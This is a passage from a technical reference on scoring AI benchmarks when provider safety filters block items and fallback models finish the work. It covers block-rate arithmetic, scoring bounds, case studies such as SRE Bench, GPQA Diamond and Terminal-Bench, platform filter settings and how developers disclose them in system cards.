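The MMLU test had no blocks in computer security, which also fits the policy, because Anthropic lists education as benign. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of cybersecurity and biology questions. "Cybersecurity" is therefore too broad a category for predicting a block rate, since it includes both questions about how encryption works and requests to break into a server, and Anthropic wants to stop only the latter.

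### How the mix of topics changes the rate

Anthropic's launch figure for fallbacks was under 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded them in about 8% of tasks on its Intelligence Index, which combined ten benchmarks. Both figures can be correct because the requests cover different topics. Many of Anthropic's customers write software or do office work, while the index includes several sets of difficult science questions.

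A weighted average shows the effect:

r = Σ w · f

Here w is the share of items on a topic, f is the block rate for that topic, and r is the overall block rate. To find r, the evaluator multiplies w by f for each topic and adds the results (Σ). The table shows the same filter applied to two invented sets of requests.

| Topic | Block rate (f) | Share of customer sessions (w) | Share of benchmark tasks (w) |
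|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 60% | 2% | 11% |
| Offensive security | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Everything else | 0.5% | 97% | 88% |
| **Overall block rate (r)** | | **2.6%** | **7.9%** |

The filter blocks each topic at the same rate in both columns, but the overall block rate is three times as high for the benchmark because it contains more biology and chemistry. A benchmark of only biology and chemistry items would have a block rate of 60%.

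Artificial Analysis's other results show the same effect. It recorded fallbacks by Fable 5 on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 9% of those in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but on only 2% of GDPval-AA, a set of realistic work tasks.

The 36% block rate in the MMLU test also depends on which subjects the testers chose, because it is an average over eight subjects with equal weight. If they had left out mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, the filters would have blocked the same 43 questions out of 75, or 57%. Neither figure is the block rate for MMLU as a whole, which has 57 subjects with different numbers of questions.

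An evaluator can use the formula to plan a test by running a small sample from each topic and weighting the results. This works badly if items within a topic differ a lot. *ABC-Bench* (2026) has three biosecurity tasks for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at evading DNA synthesis screening, more than half of the attempts at designing DNA fragments, and none of the attempts at programming a laboratory robot. An average refusal rate for biosecurity would describe none of these tasks, so the evaluator should define topics by the type of task as well as by subject.

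Anthropic also counts sessions, which can contain many requests, while many Intelligence Index tasks are single questions. If a session counts as affected whenever any of its requests triggers a filter, the rate per request in ordinary use must be well below 5%. The difference between customer traffic and the benchmark is then larger than the gap between 5% and 8%.

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens across the Intelligence Index. This figure can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 8%, because a share of tokens gives long answers more weight than short ones. The share of tasks with a fallback could be higher or lower than 4%.

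### How small rates add up in long tasks

An agent that takes many turns gives the filters many chances to fire. If the chance of a block is q on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one block in n turns is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a filter blocks each turn independently with probability q, the chance that all n turns of a task get through is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 0.5% and 50 turns, that is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so about 22% of tasks are blocked at least once.

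| Chance of a block per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 78% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 99.8% |

A low fallback rate per turn could therefore account for the 20.9% of Terminal-Bench trials that had a fallback. If a typical trial took 50 turns, a rate just under 0.5% would be enough.

ExploitBench also shows how a moderate block rate per turn can affect almost every attempt. The filters fired after an average of 27 turns, and the harness allowed up to 300. A constant one-in-27 chance on each turn would give the same average and stop practically every attempt within 300 turns. The real chance probably wasn't constant, because an agent may spend its early turns reading code and write the exploit later.

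Turns in the same task usually aren't independent, which can greatly change the share of tasks that get blocked. Suppose the average rate is again 0.5% per turn, but all the blocks fall on 1% of tasks, where the filter fires on half of the turns. After 50 turns, only about 1% of tasks will have been blocked at least once, compared with 22% if the risk were the same everywhere. Real benchmarks probably lie between these cases, since blocks cluster by subject but an agent can also open a file that triggers a filter halfway through an otherwise harmless task.

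An evaluator who knows only the average block rate per turn can't tell which case applies. A safer method is to run a sample of complete tasks in the harness planned for the real test and count how many are blocked at least once. The sample should include the real data files, because LatchBio's agents often ran several commands before a filter stopped them.

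## Scoring a benchmark when some items were blocked

An evaluator who finds blocked items in a results file can count each one as a failure, drop them all, accept the fallback model's answers, or report the lowest and highest scores the model could have earned without the filter. The choice can change the score by tens of percentage points, mostly because the four methods estimate different things.

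### What each rule estimates

Let b be the share of all items that a filter blocked, c the share that the tested model answered correctly without a block, and f the share that a filter blocked and the fallback then answered correctly. The table applies the four rules to the 100-question example from the start of this reference. The model answers 63 unblocked questions correctly, the filters block 30, and the fallback answers 24 of those 30 correctly.

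| Rule | Formula | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count blocks as failures | c | 63% | How often a customer without a fallback gets a right answer |
| Drop blocked items | c / (1 − b) | 90% | The model's ability on the items the filters let through |
| Accept fallback answers | c + f | 87% | How often a customer with that fallback gets a right answer |
| Report bounds | c to c + b | 63% to 93% | The range that must contain the model's ability on the whole benchmark |

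In this example, dropping the blocked items gives the same 90% the model would have scored with no filters, because the model is equally good at both groups of questions. It gets 63 of the 70 unblocked questions right and would have got 27 of the 30 blocked ones right. If it could answer only 15 of the blocked questions, its true score would be 78%, but dropping them would still give 90%.

The bounds don't depend on the two groups being alike. Let a be the share of blocked items that the model would have answered correctly if no filter had fired. Then:

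capability = c + b × a

The evaluator knows b and c but not a. Since a must lie between 0 and 1:

c ≤ capability ≤ c + b

Counting every blocked item as wrong gives the lowest possible score, and counting every blocked item as right gives the highest. This range holds whatever caused the blocks, and the same worst-case reasoning works for a survey in which some people didn't answer. The drawback is that the range is as wide as the share of items blocked, so a benchmark with 60% of its items blocked gives a 60-point range.

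Dropping the blocked items amounts to assuming that a equals c / (1 − b), the success rate on the unblocked items. If that is wrong, the error is:

error = b × (c / (1 − b) − a)

When a filter blocks few items, even a bad assumption about how the model would have done on them has little effect on the score. If it blocks 2% of items and the model is 30 points worse on them than on the rest, dropping them inflates the score by only 0.6 points. If it blocks 40%, dropping them inflates the score by 12 points.

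Dropping items is reasonable when they are missing for reasons unrelated to the items themselves, such as random server failures. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random". A deployment filter, however, removes items because of their subject, and models are usually better at some subjects than others. Among agent tasks, it also tends to remove the longer ones.

An evaluator can weaken the assumption that blocked items are like unblocked ones by scoring each subject separately and weighting the subjects by their share of the benchmark. Suppose a security benchmark has 50 items on network protocols and 50 on malware. The filters block 10 of the protocol items and 40 of the malware items. The model solves 28 of the remaining 40 protocol items (70%) and 1 of the remaining 10 malware items (10%). Dropping the blocked items gives 29 out of 50, or 58%. Weighting the two subjects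 equally gives 40%, and requires only that blocked and unblocked items be alike within each subject. But the malware score is based on only ten items, and if the filters had blocked all 50, the evaluator would have no malware score to use.

Dropping items also makes models hard to compare if each developer's filters remove different items, because each model is effectively scored on a different test. The evaluator can instead score every model on only the items that no filter blocked, much as *Agents' Last Exam* compared models on the tasks Fable 5 did alone. This makes the comparison fair, but the remaining benchmark is smaller and lacks most of the sensitive material.

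Model refusals leave a similar gap in a measurement of ability, because a model that declines a question may still be able to answer it. An evaluator should therefore add model refusals to b when calculating the bounds. In a score of the deployed system, refusals count as ordinary failures unless the test is meant to check that the model refuses.

### SRE Bench with three quarters of the tasks affected

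Vals AI publishes the data needed to try these rules on a real benchmark. In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI reports that it ran the model with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated several scores with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. The SRE Bench score changed the most among the benchmarks listed, falling from 22.90% to 10.69%. A fallback helped with 195 of its 262 tasks.

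SRE Bench tests reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* reports that experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs for it, so that no model could recognise them from its training data. They compiled these programs in different ways, many with protections against analysis, to make the 262 tasks. Each task has six parts and counts as fully solved only if the model completes all six. A high block rate is unsurprising because Anthropic still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs and one of the benchmark's five subjects is malware.

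The two percentages imply how many tasks the model solved with and without help: 22.90% of 262 is 60 and 10.69% is 28.

| Who did the work | Tasks | Fully solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 67 | 28 | 41.8% |
| Fable 5.1 with a fallback, or a fallback alone | 195 | 32 | 16.4% |
| All tasks | 262 | 60 | 22.9% |

A customer without a fallback would therefore fully solve about 11% of these tasks, and one with Vals AI's fallback settings about 23%. Dropping the affected tasks gives a score of 41.8%. The lower bound for the model's own ability on the whole benchmark is 28 out of 262, or 10.7%. The upper bound is 223 out of 262, or 85.1%, which assumes that Fable 5.1 would have solved all 195 affected tasks.

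That range is too wide to rank Fable 5.1. *SRE-Bench*, a summary from Columbia University's DAPLab, which worked on the benchmark with Vals AI and UC Berkeley, gives 31.5% as the best full-solve rate among five frontier models, and Fable 5.1's rate could be far above or far below that.

It is tempting to use the 41.8% instead, but its meaning depends on which 67 tasks the filters left alone. The difficulty of SRE Bench varies enormously by subject. Vals AI gives these results for the strongest of five models in its breakdown:

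| Subject | Tasks fully solved by the strongest model |
|---|---|
| Firmware (only 6 tasks) | 83% |
| Network protocols | 66% |
| File formats | 44% |
| Malware | 8% |
| Games | 0% |

A result of 41.8% would be mediocre if most of the 67 tasks were about network protocols and outstanding if most were about malware or games. A breakdown of the 195 affected tasks by subject would largely resolve this uncertainty, but the published figures cover only the benchmark as a whole.

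Task length is a reason to think 41.8% is too high. In the runs Vals AI plotted, an agent solved one unprotected network-protocol program in 45 steps, but took 451 steps on a protected file-format program and completed only three of its six parts. A filter has about ten times as many chances to fire during the longer run, so the tasks it doesn't block are probably easier than average. However, an agent that gives up early also gives the filter few chances to fire, which would put some failures among the 67 unblocked tasks and lower the score somewhat.

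Two extra assumptions narrow the range. The first, that Fable 5.1 would have solved on its own at least the 32 affected tasks that were solved with a fallback's help, raises the lower bound from 10.7% to 22.9%. This assumption seems likely to hold, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its system card. The second, that the affected tasks were at least as hard for Fable 5.1 as the 67 it worked on alone, lowers the upper bound from 85.1% to 41.8%.

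| Assumption | Range for Fable 5.1's ability |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% to 85.1% |
| Fable 5.1 alone would do at least as well as it did with fallbacks | 22.9% to 85.1% |
| The affected tasks were also no easier than the others | 22.9% to 41.8% |

A range of 23% to 42% is a sensible best guess, though the upper end is less certain than the lower end. An evaluator who publishes this range should publish the widest range alongside it, so that readers who doubt an assumption can see how much it affects the result.

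The scoring rule also matters much more here than the usual error bars. Vals AI gives the 22.90% score a standard error of 2.60 points. For single-run benchmarks, it divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, and it notes that this leaves out variation across prompts, deployment settings and repeated runs. Allowing for the choice of items, the 95% limits on the bounds would run from about 7% to 89%. Ten times as many tasks would shrink the extra few points at each end to about one, but the 74-point gap between the bounds would remain.

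SRE Bench also has a capability score, the share of all 1,572 task parts that a model completes. If a log shows that Fable 5.1 finished three of a task's six parts before a filter fired, the evaluator can credit those three and treat only the other three as unknown. The bounds on the capability score would then be narrower than the bounds on full solves, which give no credit for parts finished before a block.

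### GPQA Diamond and a fallback that is nearly as good

On GPQA Diamond, a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with a fallback and 55.56% with blocks counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that counting blocks as failures moved it from second place to 94th on Vals AI's leaderboard. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the unfiltered model, scored 94.1%, averaged over five trials.

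Counting blocks as failures therefore underestimated the model's ability by nearly 39 points, while accepting fallback answers came within a point of it. The fallback estimate was close mostly because the two models happened to perform similarly on this benchmark. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reports that Opus 4.8 scores 92.42% by itself. Fallback answers give a good estimate of a model's ability only on a test where the two models are about equally good, and such a test is of little use for measuring what the newer model adds. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

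Vals AI didn't publish the number of blocked questions, but the two scores allow an estimate. It asks each of the 198 questions with two styles of prompt, one of which includes worked examples, for a total of 396 answers. A score of 93.18% is 369 correct answers and 55.56% is 220, so 149 of the correct answers had help from Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 got its usual 92.42% of the blocked questions right, the filters blocked about 161 answers:

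149 / 0.9242 ≈ 161, or about 41% of 396

This block share is an estimate, but the true value must be between 37.6% and 44.4%. The filters must have blocked at least the 149 answers that changed from right to wrong. The only others they could have blocked are the 27 that were wrong even with the fallback, so the total can't exceed 176.

With the estimate of 161 blocked questions, Fable 5 answered 220 of 235 unblocked questions correctly, or 93.6%, and the bounds on its ability are 55.6% to 96.2%. The 93.6% nearly matches Mythos 5's score, but this is weaker evidence for dropping blocked items than it looks, because the number of blocks could be anywhere from 149 to 176, and the score with blocked items dropped runs from 89.1% to 100% across that range. Dropping them probably worked well here, because a model that gets almost everything right has little room to be worse on the blocked questions.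 That wouldn't carry over to a benchmark as hard as SRE Bench.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that its main scores use a fallback because the refusal rate was high, and lists GPQA, Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro and MMMU as the benchmarks mainly affected. Without the fallback, one of the strongest models available would have ranked below many much older ones in science. But a reader who saw only the 93.18% score wouldn't know that another model had answered about two fifths of the questions.

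### Terminal-Bench and the loss on affected trials

The best data for measuring how much a fallback lowers a score come from benchmarks where a developer has tested the same weights with and without filters. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 five times on each of the 89 tasks, for 445 trials per model.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the filters | 88.0% |
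| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 finishing 20.9% of trials | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

The filters and fallback cost 3.7 points overall. If they made no difference to the trials where no filter fired, the whole loss came from the other 20.9%:

3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 17.7 points

So the success rate on the affected trials would have been about 17.7 points lower than the same model's without filters. This gap is surprisingly large, because Opus 4.8 is only 5.3 points behind Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark. If Opus 4.8 had done the affected trials from the start with its usual disadvantage, the overall loss would have been about 1.1 points.

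Part of the difference may come from switching models in the middle of a task. Opus 4.8 takes over half-finished work without the private reasoning behind it, so it may have to reread files or may abandon an approach that was about to succeed. Opus 4.8 may also be unusually weak on the tasks that trigger filters. Anthropic's averages can't separate these explanations, but results for each task could. An evaluator would compare the trials that Opus 4.8 took over with trials of the same tasks that it did alone. If it did much worse when taking over, the switch would be the likely cause.

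Chance could also account for much of the gap. If all trials were independent and Fable 5 also had 445 of them, the standard error of the 3.7-point difference would be about 2.3 points, and the 95% interval would run from a 0.8-point gain to an 8.2-point loss. Dividing by 0.209 gives an interval for the effect on an affected trial, which runs from a 4-point gain to a 39-point loss. The 17.7-point estimate is therefore very rough, even though this interval is probably somewhat too wide because all the models attempted the same 89 tasks, which reduces the role of chance.

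Vals AI's own run of Terminal-Bench 2.1 produced a similar result for Fable 5.1. Fallbacks assisted 23 of 267 attempts, and counting those as failures lowered the score from 85.02% (227 successes) to 79.03% (211 successes).

| Who did the work | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 244 | 211 | 86.5% |
| Fable 5.1 with a fallback, or a fallback alone | 23 | 16 | 69.6% |

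The assisted attempts did worse by about 17 points, but this compares different tasks, so it doesn't measure how much the fallback lowered the score. The sample is also tiny, with 16 successes in 23 attempts, so the true success rate could plausibly be between about 49% and 84%. Fable 5.1's ability on this set lies between 79.0% and 87.6%. These bounds are much more useful than those on SRE Bench because the block share is only 8.6%.

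If a benchmark repeats each task and a filter blocks two of five attempts at one of them, the evaluator can also estimate the model's ability on that task from the other three. This is usually better than dropping the task, because it preserves the mix of subjects. However, the remaining attempts may be unrepresentative. For example, an agent may have avoided the filter with a cautious approach that failed, but triggered it with a more aggressive approach just before it would have succeeded.

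Anthropic has since published scores with better error estimates. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of 66 tasks, it reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 52.3% for Opus 5, each with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. The 5.1-point gap between Mythos and Fable, which are two versions of the same model, is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not just chance.

The section doesn't give a fallback rate for Fable 5.1, so readers can't repeat the division from Terminal-Bench 2.1. If Opus 5 was the fallback and its usual 8.6-point disadvantage applied to the affected trials, about 59% of trials would have had to fall back to produce a 5.1-point loss. If each affected trial lost 17.7 points, as the estimate for Fable 5 suggests, the share would be about 29%. Publishing the fallback rate would distinguish between these two very different explanations of the loss.

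For a customer, switching models is usually better than stopping. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* recommends turning on a fallback to avoid losing progress. Someone who needs the work done would reasonably prefer a 70% chance of success from a combination of models to certain failure. But the combined result doesn't measure the first model on its own.

### One practical score or several scores

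Many readers want a single score, and there is a good case for giving them the one that includes fallback answers. These readers are choosing a service, and one that answers most blocked questions with a slightly weaker model is much more useful to them than one that returns nothing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report both a model's peak score and what a developer can count on in practice. Artificial Analysis included all fallback answers in its Intelligence Index, where Fable 5 came first with 64.9.

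A benchmark can have more than one "practical" score, because API customers choose whether to use a fallback. On SRE Bench, the practical score is 22.90% for a customer who turns the fallback on and 10.69% for one who doesn't. An evaluator who publishes only one of these scores has decided for the reader which kind of customer to consider.

The choice can also change which model scores higher. Vals AI (2026) reported in July that it had also calculated both scores for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

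| Model | Fallback answers accepted | Assisted attempts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Opus 5 | 84.64% | 81.27% |

Fable 5.1 leads by 0.4 points under one rule, and Opus 5 leads by 2.2 points under the other. Neither lead is large enough to rule out chance, and Vals AI ran Opus 5 at a lower effort setting on this benchmark. Leaderboards still rank models on leads this small. On 16 November 2026, Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* showed the top three models on the Vals Index within 0.9 points of each other. In September, counting assisted tasks as failures had lowered Fable 5.1's score on that index by 1.0 point, from 67.87% to 66.85%.

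A combined index can also hide a large effect. When Vals AI counted Fable 5's blocks as failures in June, the model's Vals Index score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, though the same rule change lost it credit for more than a third of GPQA Diamond. The index mostly averages legal, financial and programming work, so it is a reasonable guide for a company doing that sort of work but a poor one for a laboratory.

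Small changes in score can be easy to overinterpret. Fable 5.1's score on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark fell from 6.67% to 5.83% when assisted tasks were counted as failures. That is an eighth of its successes, but a single task in a set of 120 would produce exactly that change. Its score on another legal benchmark, Legal Research Bench, fell from 55.29% to 54.33%.

Publishing several scores takes little extra work, because one run with fallback can supply them all. An evaluator can use the fallback counts in UK AISI's Inspect logs to accept answers that used fallback for one score and mark them as failures for another. The second score may be slightly lower than a run without fallback would give, since an agent that retries after a block sometimes gets through. For most purposes, that error is much smaller than the difference between scores under the two rules.

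A useful report includes at least the score with fallbacks, the score with blocks counted as failures, and the number of affected items out of the total. A reader can use these to calculate the success rates on unaffected and affected items and the bounds on the model's ability. Vals AI gave all three figures for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The count is missing for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, so the 41% block share is an estimate.

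The number of attempts on which filters fired matters even when the two scores are identical. Vals AI found that fallbacks on CyberBench, one of its security benchmarks, didn't change Opus 5's published score. That could happen if every attempt a fallback took over failed, since those attempts score zero under both rules. The filters may have fired on one attempt or many, and without a count, the matching scores would look like evidence that the filters never fired.

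## Adjustable safety settings and their disclosure in published scores

Anyone who wants to repeat a run or compare it with another needs to know which filter settings the evaluator chose and which the provider fixed, as well as the number of blocks. Akter and colleagues had to turn Google's filters off for their 2023 tests of Gemini Pro. Google has since changed the default on Google Cloud, so an evaluator who leaves the settings alone today may also be testing with the filters off. Readers therefore need the date and platform to know what a paper means by "default settings".

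### What an ordinary customer can change

| Service | What the customer can change | What the customer can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Blocking thresholds for four categories of harm | Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information |
| Azure OpenAI | Severity thresholds for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Turning these filters off takes Microsoft's approval |
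| Amazon Bedrock | An optional guardrail that the customer writes and attaches to requests | The model developer's own filters, such as Anthropic's |
| OpenAI's API | Whether to add the Moderation API, and which interface and features to use | The cyber, biology and misalignment safeguards |
| Anthropic's API | Whether a fallback answers after a block, and which model it is | The safety classifiers |

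The safety settings that all customers can adjust mostly cover offensive content, while the filters that block the most capability-test items cover biology and cybersecurity. An evaluator who writes "safety filters off" may therefore have turned off only the filters for insults and sexual content. Vetted customers can get some of the filters relaxed that other customers cannot change.

On Amazon Bedrock, a guardrail is a separate layer that the customer adds. A Claude run without one still goes through Anthropic's classifiers, though it is easy to misread as unfiltered. A block can come from either layer.

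Similar setting names can also have nearly opposite meanings on different platforms. On Bedrock, a content filter at "high" strength blocks the most. On Azure, a "high" threshold blocks only the most severe content, and Google's "BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH" is also its most lenient blocking threshold. If a methods section describes filters only as "set to high", readers may not be able to tell how strict they were, so evaluators should report the exact name and value of each setting.

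### How Google's thresholds work

Google Cloud lets customers set a threshold for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For each category, the filter gives a response two scores between 0 and 1. The probability score estimates how likely the response is to belong to the category, and the severity score estimates how harmful it might be. The filter then classifies each score as negligible, low, medium or high.

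By default, the API blocks a response if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the threshold. Google Cloud's web console uses only the probability score. If a response has a low probability of being hate speech but a high severity, the API would block it at "BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH", but the console would allow it at "Block few", which looks like the same setting.

Google Cloud's documentation is also inconsistent about the default threshold. Its list of thresholds gives "OFF" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and every later model. Later on the same page, the instructions for sending a raw web request still give "BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE" as the default. The list is more specific about models and is probably the current one. An evaluator can avoid the problem by setting the threshold in every request and saving it with the results.

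Google offers two settings that stop these filters from blocking. "OFF" returns no safety scores, while "BLOCK_NONE" returns the scores without acting on them, though not every customer can use it. "BLOCK_NONE" is much more useful to an evaluator, who can tell from one run which responses each threshold would have blocked and then calculate a test score for every setting without sending the questions again.

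Neither option rules out other filters on the responses. Google Cloud says it doesn't update the configurable filters for a model version already released. But in the BioTIER tests described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro had no API refusals on hazardous biology prompts in May 2026 and a great many in July. If Google's policy held for the API used in those tests, some other filter must have caused the change, and no threshold available to customers would have revealed it.

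### One model name, several systems

The platform matters even when the customer changes no settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for its newest general-access model, developers can buy the model from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. UK AISI's harness ignored the server-side fallback setting on all three of those clouds.

A customer may also have access to the same weights under two sets of filters. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, runs on Mythos 5.1. A developer at one of these companies who uses an ordinary API account gets Fable 5.1 and its cyber filter. In some of its other interfaces, Anthropic turns fallback on and doesn't let the customer turn it off.

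A model's limits can also depend on the user's age. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Evaluators who test through a chat account should therefore record the account's age setting as well as its subscription.

A more basic problem is that a short name can refer to several models. "Gemini 4" covers at least three, called Argon, Carbon and Neon, and "GPT-6.2" covers Astra and Sol. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a model released in September, and its details may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

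Published Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for Fable 5.1 differ by as much as 12 points. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 91.4%. Vals AI reported 85.02% on the same day, or 79.03% with fallback-assisted attempts counted as failures. Both companies ran the model at maximum effort and allowed fallback to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The harness may explain much of the gap between the two higher figures, and chance could explain some of it. Any of the three figures could be quoted as "Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score", but that label omits the harness and how fallback-assisted attempts were counted.

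### What testing companies disclose

Artificial Analysis puts the fallback setting in some of its model names. Its July cost comparison listed "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)" (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and its later model pages use labels such as "Max, Default Fallback". This is useful because the label stays with the score when someone copies a chart. But the company doesn't do this consistently. Its September announcement of Fable 5.1's results compares the model with "Claude Fable 5 (max)" and leaves the fallback out of the name.

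The label also can't show how much the fallback models contributed to the score. The September announcement names the two possible fallback models and reports that they produced 4% of output tokens, but it omits the number of affected tasks, which readers would need to calculate bounds on the model's ability.

Artificial Analysis' general rules also affect how blocks count. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calls for retrying API failures up to 30 times, then reviewing by hand any question that still fails. This is sensible when servers are overloaded, but it may treat providers differently if the harness counts a policy error as an API failure.

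Suppose a filter blocks a certain question on 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. If the provider reports blocks as errors, the question gets 30 attempts, and the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the provider reports blocks as successful responses, as Anthropic does, the harness has no error to retry, so it sends the question only once, with a 10% chance of getting through. Two equally strict filters could therefore affect a score very differently, depending on how the provider reports blocks. Artificial Analysis doesn't define "API failures" precisely enough for a reader to tell whether this happens.

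Artificial Analysis acknowledges that scores may fall when every available API for a model blocks a question, but says the effect "is not material". It doesn't publish the counts behind this judgement. The claim is plausible for the combined index. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions, makes up 10% of the current index. If a filter blocked 90 of those questions and the model would have answered 50 of them correctly, the HLE-Diamond score would fall by 5 points and the index by only 0.5 points. A 5-point fall would still matter to someone comparing models on academic knowledge.

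Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of tasks in the full Humanity's Last Exam, so the assumption of 90 blocks is not extreme. The effect on the published scores was small, partly because Opus 4.8 answered those questions.

Vals AI's note on Fable 5.1 is the most complete public record among these examples, but it omits how many tasks were affected in the Vals Index and two legal benchmarks.

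Three days later, Vals AI added a result from its RSI Index, a set of five tasks in which a model carries out AI research by itself. Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03%, ahead of Opus 5 with 32.10%. Surprisingly, the update contains no fallback count, even though Fable 5 launched with a filter for frontier AI development. That filter is narrow and may not have fired. If it did, Opus 5 may have done some of the work credited to Fable 5.1.

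### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

The Fable 5 system card states in a note to its main capability table that Fable's scores "reflect its production safeguards, including fallback to Opus 4.8", and that this is why Fable scores slightly lower than Mythos on certain benchmarks. Anyone who copies the table should include the note, so that readers know the safeguards were active during testing.

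The note doesn't give the number of affected items, which readers have to find in the rest of the card. Only four rows of the table have comparable scores for both models:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 points |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | None |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 points |

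"Slightly lower" is a fair description of the scores on these four benchmarks, but the four are not representative of the filters' effects. Three of them test ordinary programming or computer use, where the filters rarely matter. The table has no Fable 5 scores for the benchmarks where the filters would have lowered its results most, such as the biology and hacking tests.

Even Anthropic mixed up the two names. Two days after publishing the card, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures for FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench. Anyone who copied those figures before the correction would have credited the results to the unfiltered version. Anthropic listed the change in a dated changelog.

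The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is less clear. Its summary table combines the two models in one column and gives separate scores in only one row, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The note below the table covers effort and sampling settings and the number of trials, but not the fallback. Anthropic says each section of the card identifies the version tested, so readers of the table have to look up each result in its section.

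The column for the previous generation is harder to interpret. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 92.2% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages. In September, the column headed "Claude Fable 5/Mythos 5" listed 86.6% for that benchmark. If the newer figure came from Fable 5, the filters could have caused some of the 5.6-point drop, but a change in the test setup could have too. Anthropic refers readers to the system card for Claude Opus 5 for details of how it tested earlier models.

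ProgramBench tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled version. In June, Anthropic declined to give a Fable 5 score because the company's cyber classifiers block this kind of task. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* put Fable 5's fallback rate on ProgramBench at 100%. Yet the September card reports scores of 86.3% for Fable 5 and 87.6% for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic may have used the unfiltered weights under the Fable name, accepted answers from a fallback, or changed the filters before the test. The ProgramBench section doesn't explain which. We can't tell from the 86.3% score either, because it fits the June ranges for both Mythos 5 (84% to 93%, depending on how many sessions it had) and Opus 4.8 (79% to 88%), although Anthropic had also changed some scoring details by September.

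The card is also inconsistent about Mythos 5.1. Its executive summary says the model has "more permissive safeguards" in high-risk subjects, while its section on evaluation methods says the model "has no safeguards". The first description fits how Anthropic sells access, and the second may describe the version Anthropic tested internally. An outside evaluator with a Mythos 5.1 account therefore can't assume that the card's scores come from the configuration available to that account.

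### What OpenAI's and Google's cards disclose

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later. The card's change log describes what the revision clarified, including which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. Such a log helps anyone who cites a result, because a test's description can change while its score stays the same.

Google DeepMind's methodology notes give sampling settings and sources of scores. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, the company reported scores from a single attempt per question with default sampling settings, averaged over several trials on smaller benchmarks. Sampling settings control how much a model's answers vary but don't control the safety filters, so "default sampling settings" leaves the filter thresholds unspecified.

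According to the same notes, most scores for competing models came from the companies that made them. A table compiled this way can list a Gemini score from one configuration beside a Claude score that includes a fallback, and it may omit the original footnote. Google DeepMind ran some of the missing tests itself through the competitors' official APIs, so the questions would have passed through those companies' production filters.

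An older Google card, for Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, was more exact about access. It named the API Google used, AI Studio, and the full model identifier, "gemini-2.5-flash-preview-05-20". Another evaluator could therefore send the same questions to the same model through the same interface, but the card omitted the safety thresholds, which would have added only one line.

Some newer model cards spread their information over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for known limitations, acceptable uses and the approach to evaluating content safety. *Model cards*, the company's index to these documents, lists the latest update to the Gemini 4 Argon card as 13 October 2026. The index gives only one date per card, so anyone who cites a result should save a copy of the version they used.

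### Public safety benchmarks and reporting standards

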